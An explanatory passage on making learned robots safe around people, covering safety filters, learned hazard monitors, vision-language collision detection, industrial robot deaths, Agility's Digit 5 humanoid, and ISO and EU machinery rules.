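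Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) followed the Berkeley plan more closely in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They trained a policy in simulation and let it continue learning on a physical KUKA arm, with joint speeds capped at 20 degrees per second. During adaptation they cut the permitted safety cost to a tenth of its value in simulation. This made the robot more cautious in the real world, but its speed cap did not rise as its record improved. The safety cost covered joints that turned too far, not harm to bystanders.

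The successor most relevant to human contact is a robot that takes small objects from a person's open palm. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained it in simulation with a flat plate in place of the person's hand. When the reward covered only reaching the object, the robot pressed with more than 50 newtons in 52% of simulated attempts. Adding rewards for gentle contact and smooth movement reduced this to 0.2%. On the physical robot, they also put a fixed cap of 0.30 joules on the kinetic energy of the robot's hand, which limits its speed to about 0.8 metres per second.

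An energy cap limits the danger better than a torque limit, because a weak motor can still build up speed over a long swing. A torque of 1.8 N·m that turns a joint by 57 degrees can add as much as 1.8 joules, six times the cap, if friction absorbs none of it. In 360 handovers with 12 people, the contact force always stayed below 10 newtons. By the rule of three, the true rate of harder contact could still be as high as about 0.8% per handover, and possibly higher, because each person took part about 30 times. The participants were also holding out a hand for the robot to touch, and the policy had finished learning before the handovers began.

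## Safety filters: what happens when a trained robot is interrupted

A cap on force or energy makes a collision milder but doesn't prevent it. To prevent collisions, engineers commonly leave the trained policy unchanged and add a safety filter, a separate program that checks each movement the policy proposes and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe movement or a stop. Google's waste-sorting robots had a simple version, which cut a movement short if the arm was about to hit something.

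With a safety filter, a robot can work near people even if its policy was trained without them. But the policy usually learned from demonstrations that ran without the filter, so each correction the filter makes can leave the robot in a position that no demonstration covered.

### The nearest safe movement

Let $a$ be the movement the policy proposes and $h$ the safety margin, which is positive while the robot is far enough from an obstacle. One widely used type of filter, based on a control barrier function, solves a small optimisation problem many times per second:

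$$\min_{\tilde a}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\tilde a - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(\tilde a) + \alpha h \ge 0$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the movement the robot makes, $\dot h(\tilde a)$ is the rate at which that movement changes the margin, and $\alpha$ is a positive number the engineer chooses. The first part keeps $\tilde a$ close to the policy's choice, and the condition limits how fast the margin may shrink. A margin that starts at $h_0$ and never shrinks faster than $\alpha h$ is at least $h_0e^{-\alpha t}$ after time $t$, so it never reaches zero.

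Suppose the gripper must stay at least 10 cm from a person's hand and is now 16 cm away, so the margin $h$ is 6 cm. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 12 cm per second. The policy outputs a velocity of 40 cm per second towards the hand and 10 cm per second sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards the hand to 12 cm per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

If the hand is also moving towards the gripper at 30 cm per second, the gripper has to back away at 18 cm per second to satisfy the condition. A filter that treated the hand as stationary would let the gripper keep advancing, and the 6 cm margin would be gone in less than a fifth of a second. The mathematical guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the filter models the hand's motion.

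### How small errors grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why a policy that learned by imitation does so badly once it leaves the demonstrated path. Suppose the policy's error rate is $\varepsilon = 0.001$ per step in situations the expert encountered, and each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1. Over $T = 100$ steps, the expected total penalty is about $\varepsilon T = 0.1$ if errors don't compound. If an error can lead to unfamiliar situations and further errors, the worst-case bound is $\varepsilon T^2 = 10$.

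*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple way to see where the square comes from. The first error happens at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the robot is completely lost from then on, it wastes the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} \approx 4.9$$

That is about half the general bound, but still 49 times the cost without compounding.

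A filter can push the robot off its path even when the policy has made no error. If the policy cannot recover from a single correction at step 50, the robot wastes 50 steps, ten times the number expected from the policy's own errors. If the policy recovers within a few steps, the correction wastes very few. Ross and colleagues show that the total loss grows only in proportion to $T$ when the policy can recover quickly from mistakes.

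Their remedy, DAgger, is to run the learned policy, ask the expert for the right action in each situation it reaches, and retrain the policy on the answers. This would work for robots with safety filters too, but a developer would have to run an unfinished policy near people to collect situations that involve them.

The problem can be worse for robots than for programs that choose among a few discrete options. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that a suitable training loss can remove the dependence on task length when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that this proof needs a kind of exact match with the expert that a robot choosing from a continuous range of movements can't achieve. It proves that for simple, smooth policies, errors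 can grow exponentially with task length, even in a physical system that naturally settles down after a disturbance.

Their results also suggest two remedies. One is a more complex policy, such as one that carries out a short sequence of movements, called a chunk, before using new sensor data. The other is a set of demonstrations that covers a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) supports both, and reports that mixing clean demonstrations with deliberately noisy ones helps. Chunking has a drawback near people, because the policy doesn't react to anything new until the chunk ends, but a fast filter can react during the chunk.

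### Swerving or braking

A filter can also avoid unfamiliar situations by changing the robot's speed instead of its path. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a real person at the table. A robot arm had to put red blocks into a box while the person took the green ones. The filter draws a smooth path through the policy's next few movements. It then repeatedly calculates everywhere the person's hand could reach before the arm could stop, and brakes along the path if the two might meet. The policy's inputs are camera images and joint angles, not speeds, so slowing the arm doesn't make them unfamiliar.

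The robot finished the task in 80% of 30 trials with the braking filter, but in 43% with a control barrier function, which pushed the arm aside. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Recordings show that the barrier function often pushed the arm outside the area covered by the demonstrations and that the policy had trouble bringing it back, which would help explain the lower completion rate.

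Without a filter, the robot finished 77% of trials but broke the safety rule in every one. The rule requires the arm to be at a complete stop whenever a collision is possible, and the unfiltered arm kept moving, so a violation does not necessarily mean that the robot hit the person. Contact can also happen when the robot follows the rule, because a person can bump into a stationary arm. This is probably why HABIT's pausing policy still had collisions.

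The guarantee holds only if the system measures the hand's position within a known error and the hand never exceeds a set speed. Braking also can't get the robot past a stationary obstacle, so if the person rests a forearm across the path, the robot has to wait.

### Intervention-Robust VLA

A filter that allows detours needs a policy that can finish the task from wherever the detour leaves the robot. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) tried to train such a policy by changing the demonstrations. It used a control barrier function like the one above. An object detector finds the obstacle in the camera image, depth measurements give its shape, and the software encloses the obstacle and the robot's hand in ellipsoids that must not overlap.

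A Franka arm had two tasks: putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. In every test, an obstacle blocked the direct path. The researchers trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 on 50 ordinary demonstrations per task plus 150 more of one of three kinds:

- In ordinary demonstrations, obstacles stood nearby but the operator could take the direct path.
- In varied demonstrations, there was no obstacle, but the operator took curved paths or veered left or right.
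- In avoidance demonstrations, an obstacle blocked the way, and the operator went over it or around either side.

The table shows how often each policy finished the task in 20 trials. Without a filter, the policies trained on ordinary demonstrations hit the obstacle every time, so none of the successes in the first column was safe. With the filter, no trial in the table involved a collision.

| Task and model | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, with filter | Varied, with filter | Avoidance, with filter |
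|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The results for π0.5 show the second mismatch clearly. The filter made it safe but left it with only one success in 20 attempts on each task. Varied demonstrations raised that to at least 13. GR00T also improved with varied demonstrations, from 8 successes to 14 or 15, though that gain is less certain on its own.

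Huang and colleagues support their method with a short proof. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of situations in ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the one in the new demonstrations, and $p_S$ the one the robot meets with the filter on. If a share $\beta$ of the training data is new (150 out of 200 here, or 0.75), the distance from the mixture to $p_S$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{mix}}, p_S) \le (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_0, p_S) + \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(p_\nu, p_S)$$

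where TV is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The mixture is therefore closer to $p_S$ than the ordinary data whenever the new demonstrations are. This is correct but doesn't establish much, because it assumes that the new demonstrations resemble filtered operation, and the researchers did not measure whether they do. The robot trials are the real evidence.

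Further tests strengthen that evidence. With obstacles of unfamiliar size, type or position, both new kinds of data beat ordinary data by at least 20 percentage points. With 50 extra sponge demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still succeeded in 60% of trials after avoidance training and 50% after varied training. Some of the skill also carried over between tasks. After training on 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary ones of the drawer task, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of trials, compared with 5% after ordinary data alone.

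π0.5 still needed the filter after training on the new demonstrations. Without the filter, it avoided collisions in 80% of sponge trials after varied training and 65% after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, those figures fell to 50% and 35%.

The 240 filtered trials in the table provide little evidence about safety around people, because no people took part and the obstacles never moved. The filter's condition has no term for an obstacle's speed, so if a person's hand approached, the filter would make the mistake in the worked example. It also protects only the space around the robot's hand, so the robot's elbow could still hit a person nearby.

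The finding about data is more likely to carry over. Operators can record varied paths in an empty room without putting anyone at risk or paying a second employee. Those recordings won't teach a robot to respond to a person, but they may help it finish its work after a filter has moved it out of someone's way.

### Predicting danger with a learned monitor

A geometric filter measures distances, so it can't detect that a cup is about to slip or that a held object is a knife. A learned monitor can in principle recognise such dangers from examples. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) adds one to a policy that predicts future video as well as movements. Before the robot executes each chunk of movement, which lasts about one second, the system generates an image of the likely outcome, and a small network called Safe-Guard scores the risk. If the score is too high, the robot retreats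 and the policy tries again. After three rejections in a row, the robot stops.

To obtain examples of danger, the researchers altered expert movements, ran the altered versions mostly in simulation, and labelled each one by its outcome. This produced 25,434 examples, 7,392 of them hazardous. Only 126 involved a knife near a person's hand or a sharp object near a model animal.

On 1,352 new simulated examples, Safe-Guard caught 567 of 613 hazards (92.5%) and raised false alarms on 60 of 739 safe movements (8.1%). In 400 simulated trials, it reduced the share of trials with a hazardous event, such as a collision or a dropped object, from 27.0% to 10.8%. Task success rose slightly, from 78.5% to 81.3%. In a smaller test, making the robot retreat equally often but at random reduced hazardous trials only from 27.5% to 25.0%, so interrupting the robot is not enough to get the larger reduction.

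Even so, most of the interruptions were unnecessary. In a similar run with an earlier version of the monitor, the team replayed all 9,936 chunks the policy had proposed. Only 178 were hazardous, and the monitor caught 146 of them. It also rejected 520 of the 9,758 safe chunks, a false-alarm rate of 5.3%. Because hazardous chunks were rare, these false alarms made up 78% of all rejections, or about three unnecessary retreats per minute of movement.

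On a physical arm, the Safe-Guard monitor cut hazards from 43 to 6 in 60 staged runs and raised false alarms in 3 of 60 harmless runs. The hazards involved a bottle, a cup near the table's edge and the table itself. The monitor was less effective on unfamiliar simulated tasks, where hazardous trials fell from 29.8% to 17.3%. Shan and colleagues state that it does not guarantee safety.

The only test involving a person used still images of a simulated kitchen scene. The robot makes the same cut with a knife each time, and the person's hand is either on the chopping board or out of the way. Safe-Guard got all 21 questions right, but only seven involved a hazard, and the hand wasn't moving towards the robot. Ten general-purpose AI models answered the same questions without special training. Eight recognised every hazard, but seven of those also reported a hazard in at least 86% of the safe scenes,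 apparently because they were reacting to the knife and not to the position of the hand.

### Can general models see a collision coming?

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are an attractive choice for a monitor because their training data contain many people. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, May 2026) tested whether three of them could recognise collisions in simulated homes. Each clip consisted of three moments from an episode in which a mobile robot and a person shared a room. One task was to say whether the robot was safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. The other was to predict whether either kind of collision would happen within about a second. Each task had 450 clips, split evenly among the three answers, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

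The table shows results when the models received images from the robot's viewpoint, the person's viewpoint and two outside cameras. A near miss is a clip in which the robot and the person are within 1.5 metres of each other but no collision follows.

| | Accuracy, current state | Accuracy, early warning | False alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.2% | 50.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.7% | 50.9% | 70.0% |
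| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 47.6% | 41.1% | 34.0% |
| Human expert | 75.3% | 76.0% | 22.2% |

Averaged over models and camera setups, the models recognised 39% of collisions with people that were already happening and 57% of those about to happen. Google's robotics model raised fewer false alarms but was no better at telling the situations apart. Adding depth images, which show distance, did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't relate images to the size and position of the robot's body.

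The human expert's errors show that the task is hard even for people, partly because no camera shows the robot's whole body. Simulated images don't fully explain the models' weakness, because GPT-5.5 also did poorly on real recordings of a robot moving among people. It distinguished safe moments from near-collisions 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, and raised false alarms on 10 of 12 near misses.

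Newer models still raise false alarms. GPT-6-Astra, which Shan and colleagues tested in November, raised the alarm in all 14 safe knife scenes. General models are also slow. The three best typically took 21 to 48 seconds per question when the researchers gave them extra information to improve their answers, whereas Safe-Guard adds 32 milliseconds. A slow model could still help to choose a safe task, as in AutoRT, but it can't stop a robot's arm in time.

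### A guarantee with conditions

The best argument for a geometric filter is that its guarantee doesn't depend on the policy, so a developer can replace the policy every week without repeating the safety proof. The filter also reduces the vague question of how the robot will behave around people to narrower ones about detection, human speed and stopping distance. Engineers can test a person detector on thousands of people while the robot is switched off, but they can't test a policy's reactions that way.

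If the detector misses a hand, the filter treats the space as empty. If somebody moves faster than the speed used in the model, the calculated margin is too small. An engineer can assume a higher speed, but this makes the robot stop more often. For a robot that needs 0.4 seconds to detect a hand and stop, raising the assumed speed from 1 to 2 metres per second increases the allowance for hand movement from 40 to 80 cm, which covers most of a shared table. Factory engineers make a similar calculation to set the protective separation distance.

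Caution can therefore make the robot too slow to be worth using. In the block-sorting experiment by Römer and colleagues, successful runs took 33 seconds on average with a person at the table and 22 seconds in a somewhat easier version with nobody there. That delay may be acceptable, but an owner whose robot freezes whenever a child runs past has a reason to turn the filter off. None of these experiments followed users long enough to see how many would do so.

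Even occasional disabling could undo most of the benefit. Suppose a robot hits a person in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with its filter on and in 1 of 5 with it off. (The second figure matches how often the safest unfiltered policy in *Intervention-Robust VLA* hit a familiar obstacle.) If the owner turns the filter off for a tenth of encounters, the overall rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.2 \approx 0.021$$

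or about 1 in 48, and nearly all the collisions happen while the filter is off. A better filter would hardly change that figure, but a policy that had learned to yield would reduce it directly. Such a policy would also propose fewer unsafe movements, so the filter would interrupt it less often and the owner would have less reason to turn it off.

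## Factory humanoids: from fenced areas to shared floors

A factory can avoid most of the trouble with safety filters by keeping people away from the robot, so that it works in isolation, as it did in training. Agility Robotics, an American company that rents and sells a humanoid called Digit to warehouses and factories, has taken this approach so far. In September 2026, it presented a new version of Digit that is supposed to work without a fence.

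### Why people go inside the fence

A typical cell has walls or a fence around the robot and a gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. To restart it, a worker closes the gate and presses a reset button outside. Before a repair, workers should also shut off the power, and everyone who goes in should put their own padlock on the power switch so nobody else can turn it back on.

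But cells need cleaning and repair, and some checks only work while the robot is moving. On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered a cell with three robots to adjust a sensor, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, which is based on accident record 104653.015 of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The worker told the operator to restart the robots to confirm that the repair had worked, and watched two full cycles. During the third, the worker stepped into the area of one robot. Its arm came down, struck the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a frame that holds parts in place. A probe on the jig pierced the worker's skull.

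This record does not establish that learning played any part in the death. The robot was an industrial arm, probably repeating a fixed program. A padlock on the power switch would have prevented the accident, but the test required the power to be on. Many industrial robots have a slow manual mode for such checks, but it may not reveal faults that occur only at full speed.

Other workers have died in similar ways. OHS Insider reports that in June 2016, Regina Elsea and three coworkers went into a cell to clear a sensor fault, and the robot suddenly restarted and crushed Elsea. OSHA cited the employer for letting workers enter without shutting the cell down. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes the death of an 18-year-old in December 2024. The sensors at the entrance had correctly stopped the robot, but while the worker was cleaning another sensor inside, a coworker who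 thought the cell was empty reset the machine. In a 2004 case described by SafetyNow, the gates were still closed after the accident, and the worker may have climbed the fence or crawled through an opening for products.

Four deaths in twenty years don't establish a rate, and fences have surely prevented many more. Still, three of the four began with a sensor, and OSHA's *Accident Search Results* include a worker who broke a leg in 2020 while adjusting one. Automatic cells depend on sensors that people have to clean and adjust by hand. A fenced cell is therefore usually, but not always, empty, and a robot that cannot detect people moves the same way when someone is inside.

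### Digit behind plexiglass

*Built for the Real World* describes how Agility Robotics gradually made Digit safer. The third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then connected the robot to an external safety controller, but when communication failed, the robot fell over. Next, the company put a safety computer inside the robot, which intervenes if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a controlled stop and a handheld control for the customer's staff. Agility judged that even these measures could not guarantee people's safety, so it kept every Digit behind barriers.

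Those barriers take up a lot of floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, complains in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each one needs a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres. They also rule out many of the jobs customers might want a humanoid to do, because people do those jobs in aisles and at workbenches they share with others.

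However, the fence did match the robot's training. According to Stacker, Agility trains Digit's whole-body control model on decades of simulated time in a matter of days, then runs it on the robot without further training. The model has learned to cope with bumps and pushes, much like the kicking policies at the public shows.

Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation. These hours are good evidence about batteries, motors and falls, which plexiglass barriers don't affect, but almost no evidence about encounters with people.

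### A robot that sits down

Digit 5 is supposed to notice people and get out of their way. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a company video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. According to Agility's press release, quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026), the robot uses AI algorithms and several kinds of sensor to look continuously for people, and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said the choice depends on the kind of human presence. The robot also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves.

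The detection software runs on an Nvidia computer built for safety functions. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) also mentions an independent safety controller. Agility promises that Digit will share a space with people "at a safe distance" but does not give the distance at which the robot reacts.

That wording reflects a distinction Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, drew in a talk covered by Tech Briefs (2025). Under *cooperative* safety, a person and a robot can be in the same place but don't touch the same things, while *collaborative* safety allows them to handle the same object at the same time. Agility is aiming for cooperative safety. Most of the HABIT tasks, in which a person and a robot reach across the same table, would be ruled out for Digit 5.

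Wise also said that a humanoid can't simply copy the wheeled robots that already share warehouse floors. Those robots keep their distance from everything and stop when something gets too close, but a humanoid has to touch things to be useful, so it must tell a person from a plastic bin. Agility's chief executive makes the same point in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, saying the robot must first recognise that "I'm a human, not a stone pillar".

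A detector that stops a robot for people but not for boxes makes learned perception part of the safety system. A simple laser scanner needs no training and stops the robot for both. A detector that ignores boxes could also ignore a worker who is crouching behind a stack of bins or carrying a carton that hides their upper body. Whether it does depends largely on its training data.

Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* describes a field evaluation that an earlier Digit passed in 2025. An OSHA-recognised test laboratory inspected the robot at a customer's warehouse for mechanical, electrical and interaction hazards. Agility calls the robot "regulatory-approved" on this basis. This overstates the result because the laboratory is not a regulator and, as Agility acknowledges, such evaluations apply to one site. Digit was still working behind barriers at the time.

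For the new safety system, Nvidia reports that Agility is using Nvidia's inspection laboratory to check the robot's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity before final certification by an outside body. The outside certificate will matter more because Nvidia also supplies the computer. Neither company mentions a completed certificate for Digit 5 in its account. Agility has some time left, since early customers will get the robot in mid-2027 and others later that year.

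### When switching off is dangerous

For most machines, the safest response to an emergency is to cut the power at once, which engineers call a category 0 stop. An industrial arm is bolted in place, and brakes lock its joints when the power goes off. But a humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its motors, so without power it falls and could land on the person who pressed the stop button.

Digit therefore uses a category 1 stop, which cuts power to the motors only after the robot has safely come to rest, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The drawback is that this stop needs working motors, sensors and balance software for another second or two, while a category 0 stop needs little more than a working switch. If a fault in the balance software caused the emergency, the robot has to rely on that same software to stop safely.

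The energy involved is large. Digit 5 weighs 284 pounds, or about 129 kg, and is almost 1.8 metres tall. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall can release up to

$$E = mgh = 129 \times 9.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1{,}140\ \text{J}$$

That is nearly 4,000 times the 0.30 joules that Mulkana and colleagues allowed the hand of their handover robot. If sitting lowers the centre of mass to 0.4 metres, the energy drops to about 510 joules. A seated robot can probably also lose power without tipping over. The movement that headlines called cowering has a sound mechanical purpose.

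### How far away a person has to be

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part treats the robot as an "incomplete machine". The danger also depends on the gripper, the load and the surroundings, so a second part covers the finished installation. The revision absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, and offers two main ways to protect people from a moving robot.

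One is to make contact harmless. ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on force and pressure for each region of the body, based largely on when pressure starts to hurt. The limit for the chest is 140 newtons (about the weight of 14 kg) when the robot presses or clamps someone, and twice that for a brief impact. It sets no permitted value for an impact to the head. A light arm can stay within these limits by moving slowly, but a falling humanoid can't. If a person's chest absorbed only a tenth of Digit's 1,140 joules over 5 cm, the average force would be about 2,300 newtons, eight times the limit for an impact.

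The other is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot keeps track of the distance to the nearest person and stops before the two can meet. The protective separation distance is

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $T_r$ the time the system needs to react and $T_s$ the time the robot then needs to stop. $B$ is the distance the robot covers while braking. $C$ combines allowances for errors in measuring both positions and for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the system registers it.

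Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1.0 metres per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The allowances add 0.2 metres. The first column of the table shows the result for this case. The second column doubles the reaction time. In the third, the robot stops walking as before but remains dangerous until it has sat down, which takes two seconds.

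| Part of the distance | Basic example | Reaction time doubled | Two seconds to sit down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 0.64 m | 0.80 m | 3.36 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |
| Braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.09 m | 1.35 m | 3.81 m |

Doubling the reaction time from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds adds 26 cm to the distance at which a person triggers a stop, because the person and the robot approach each other at 2.6 metres per second. The area around the robot within that distance grows by about half.

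Engineers could reduce false alarms by having a detector that processes ten images per second wait until it has found a person in three images in a row. This would filter out many brief mistakes, but it would add 0.2 seconds to the reaction time and therefore 52 cm to the safety distance.

The third column is a guess, since Agility has not said how long Digit takes to sit, but the estimate shows why stopping distances for wheeled robots don't apply to Digit. In the basic example, if the person keeps walking, the robot stops only about 20 cm away, and a machine 1.8 metres tall can easily fall on someone that close. If the system waits for the robot to sit, the protected circle covers about 46 square metres, more than twice the area of the plexiglass enclosure it replaces, but people can use that floor whenever the robot is elsewhere.

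Corners are the hardest case. A person who steps out from behind a rack may be closer than any of these distances when the robot's cameras first detect them, which is too close for the robot to react in time. The robot could slow down before every corner or use cameras in the building. Agility is pursuing something like the second option with the safety company FORT Robotics. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, mentions systems that give Digit information beyond what its own sensors provide, and a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot.

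### A standard for robots that balance

Wise said in 2025 that existing standards do not cover the safety of humanoids. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is supposed to fill the gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include four-legged robots and some wheeled ones.

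In June 2026, the standard was a committee draft under consultation. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* dates the start of the work to July 2025 and gives a three-year timetable, which points to publication in mid-2028. The draft still has to go through a wider round of comments, a vote and final approval. Digit 5 will therefore probably reach its first customers about a year before the standard is published. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version begun in January 2026.

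Novanta supplies robot makers and takes part in the working group, and the leaders of the US delegation include employees of Agility and Boston Dynamics. Few other people know as much about how these robots fail. But a company that has already chosen a design has an interest in a standard its design can meet.

The standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. It would not cover the humanoid that kicked a boy in Urumqi, because that happened in a place open to the public and perhaps also because an operator fully controlled the robot's movement. A home robot such as NEO would need a different standard. This first part also covers only the robot itself. The dangers of a shared aisle depend heavily on the aisle's layout and use, but the second part, on how to install such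 robots for a particular job, is still to come.

### What the rules leave to the maker

The established approach to machine safety uses a separate system to stop the robot, so, like a geometric safety filter, it doesn't depend on the policy. That system has to meet reliability targets under standards such as ISO 13849, commonly fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours for factory robots. By the rule of three, a company would need three million hours without such a failure to demonstrate this by experience alone. Agility's 65,000 hours, even if free of such failures, would only support a limit of about one per 22,000 hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the parts.

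This calculation works well for relays and brakes, but it covers hardware faults, and a person detector can miss a crouching worker even when every component works as built. Engineers have to measure a neural network's failure rate on images of people because they can't look it up in a parts catalogue, and the result is only as good as the choice of images.

ISO and IEC are preparing a specification for AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Agility, which contributes to it, wants makers to measure how well their models perform, identify the causes of failures, and keep checking the models after deployment. Nvidia's safety software for cameras mounted in a building includes one such check, a monitor for blocked cameras, poor light and other inputs unlike the training data. When the monitor detects one, the system goes back to relying on the robot's own safety functions.

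The same software can also switch those functions off. In Nvidia's example, a driverless forklift loads a trailer, where its sensors keep mistaking the walls and cargo for obstacles. When the building's cameras show no people in the loading area, the system mutes the forklift's onboard protection so that it can work at full speed. But if the cameras miss a worker, neither system protects that person. The monitor helps when the image is unusual, but it may not help when the detector overlooks somebody in an ordinary, well-lit image.

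None of these rules specifies what the policy's training data should contain. The closest is a planned ISO standard, *Humanoid robot datasets*, which was a working draft in April 2026. It covers the planning, quality, security and privacy of data used to train and test humanoids, but its scope does not mention recordings with people in the workspace. According to Novanta, the group behind ISO 25785-1 wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them, so that the standard doesn't go out of date as the technology changes.

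Testing how a robot behaves around people, rather than requiring people in every training dataset, is a reasonable choice, and the HABIT experiment supports it. In that experiment, a robot learned to freeze in a person's path and get hit, and it learned this from recordings that met such a requirement. A test of its behavior around people would have revealed the problem.

But leaving the policy out of the safety case means the robot spends less time working. If people approach a robot 30 times an hour, and each time it takes 20 seconds to sit down, wait and get up again, it loses ten minutes of every hour. A policy that had learned to take another route or step aside early would lose much less time, but the rules don't require one, and the customer pays for the extra downtime.

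### Learned safety functions in European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, deals directly with machine learning. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Agility plans to expand in Europe early that year, so its Digit 5 will have to comply from the start.

The regulation requires an independent body to examine systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. Manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves, but these systems need outside examination even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard. The requirement applies to the learned safety function, not the whole robot. A learned policy for carrying bins would be exempt as long as a separate system protects people, but a learned person detector might not be.

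"Might" is necessary because "self-evolving" can be read narrowly or broadly. The word clearly fits a detector that keeps learning at the customer's site. It fits less well if the maker trained the network once and then froze it, which is more common for safety functions because nobody can certify a system that keeps changing. On the narrow reading, a frozen detector would avoid the compulsory outside examination, although it could miss a worker just as easily. The broader reading, which includes frozen detectors, makes more sense for safety because it is still hard to know what a network has learned after it stops learning.

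The regulation also requires self-evolving control systems to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its decisions, and the data must remain available to the authorities for a year. After a factory accident, investigators could then check whether the detector had registered the person, which no outsider has been able to do for the Urumqi kick.

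For autonomous machines that rely on sensor data for safety, the maker's technical file must also describe, where appropriate, the data and the development, testing and validation methods. An examiner could then ask how many crouching, running or partly hidden people appear in a detector's data. But the regulation sets no minimum, so what the examiner learns depends on how much the maker recorded and how persistently the examiner asks.
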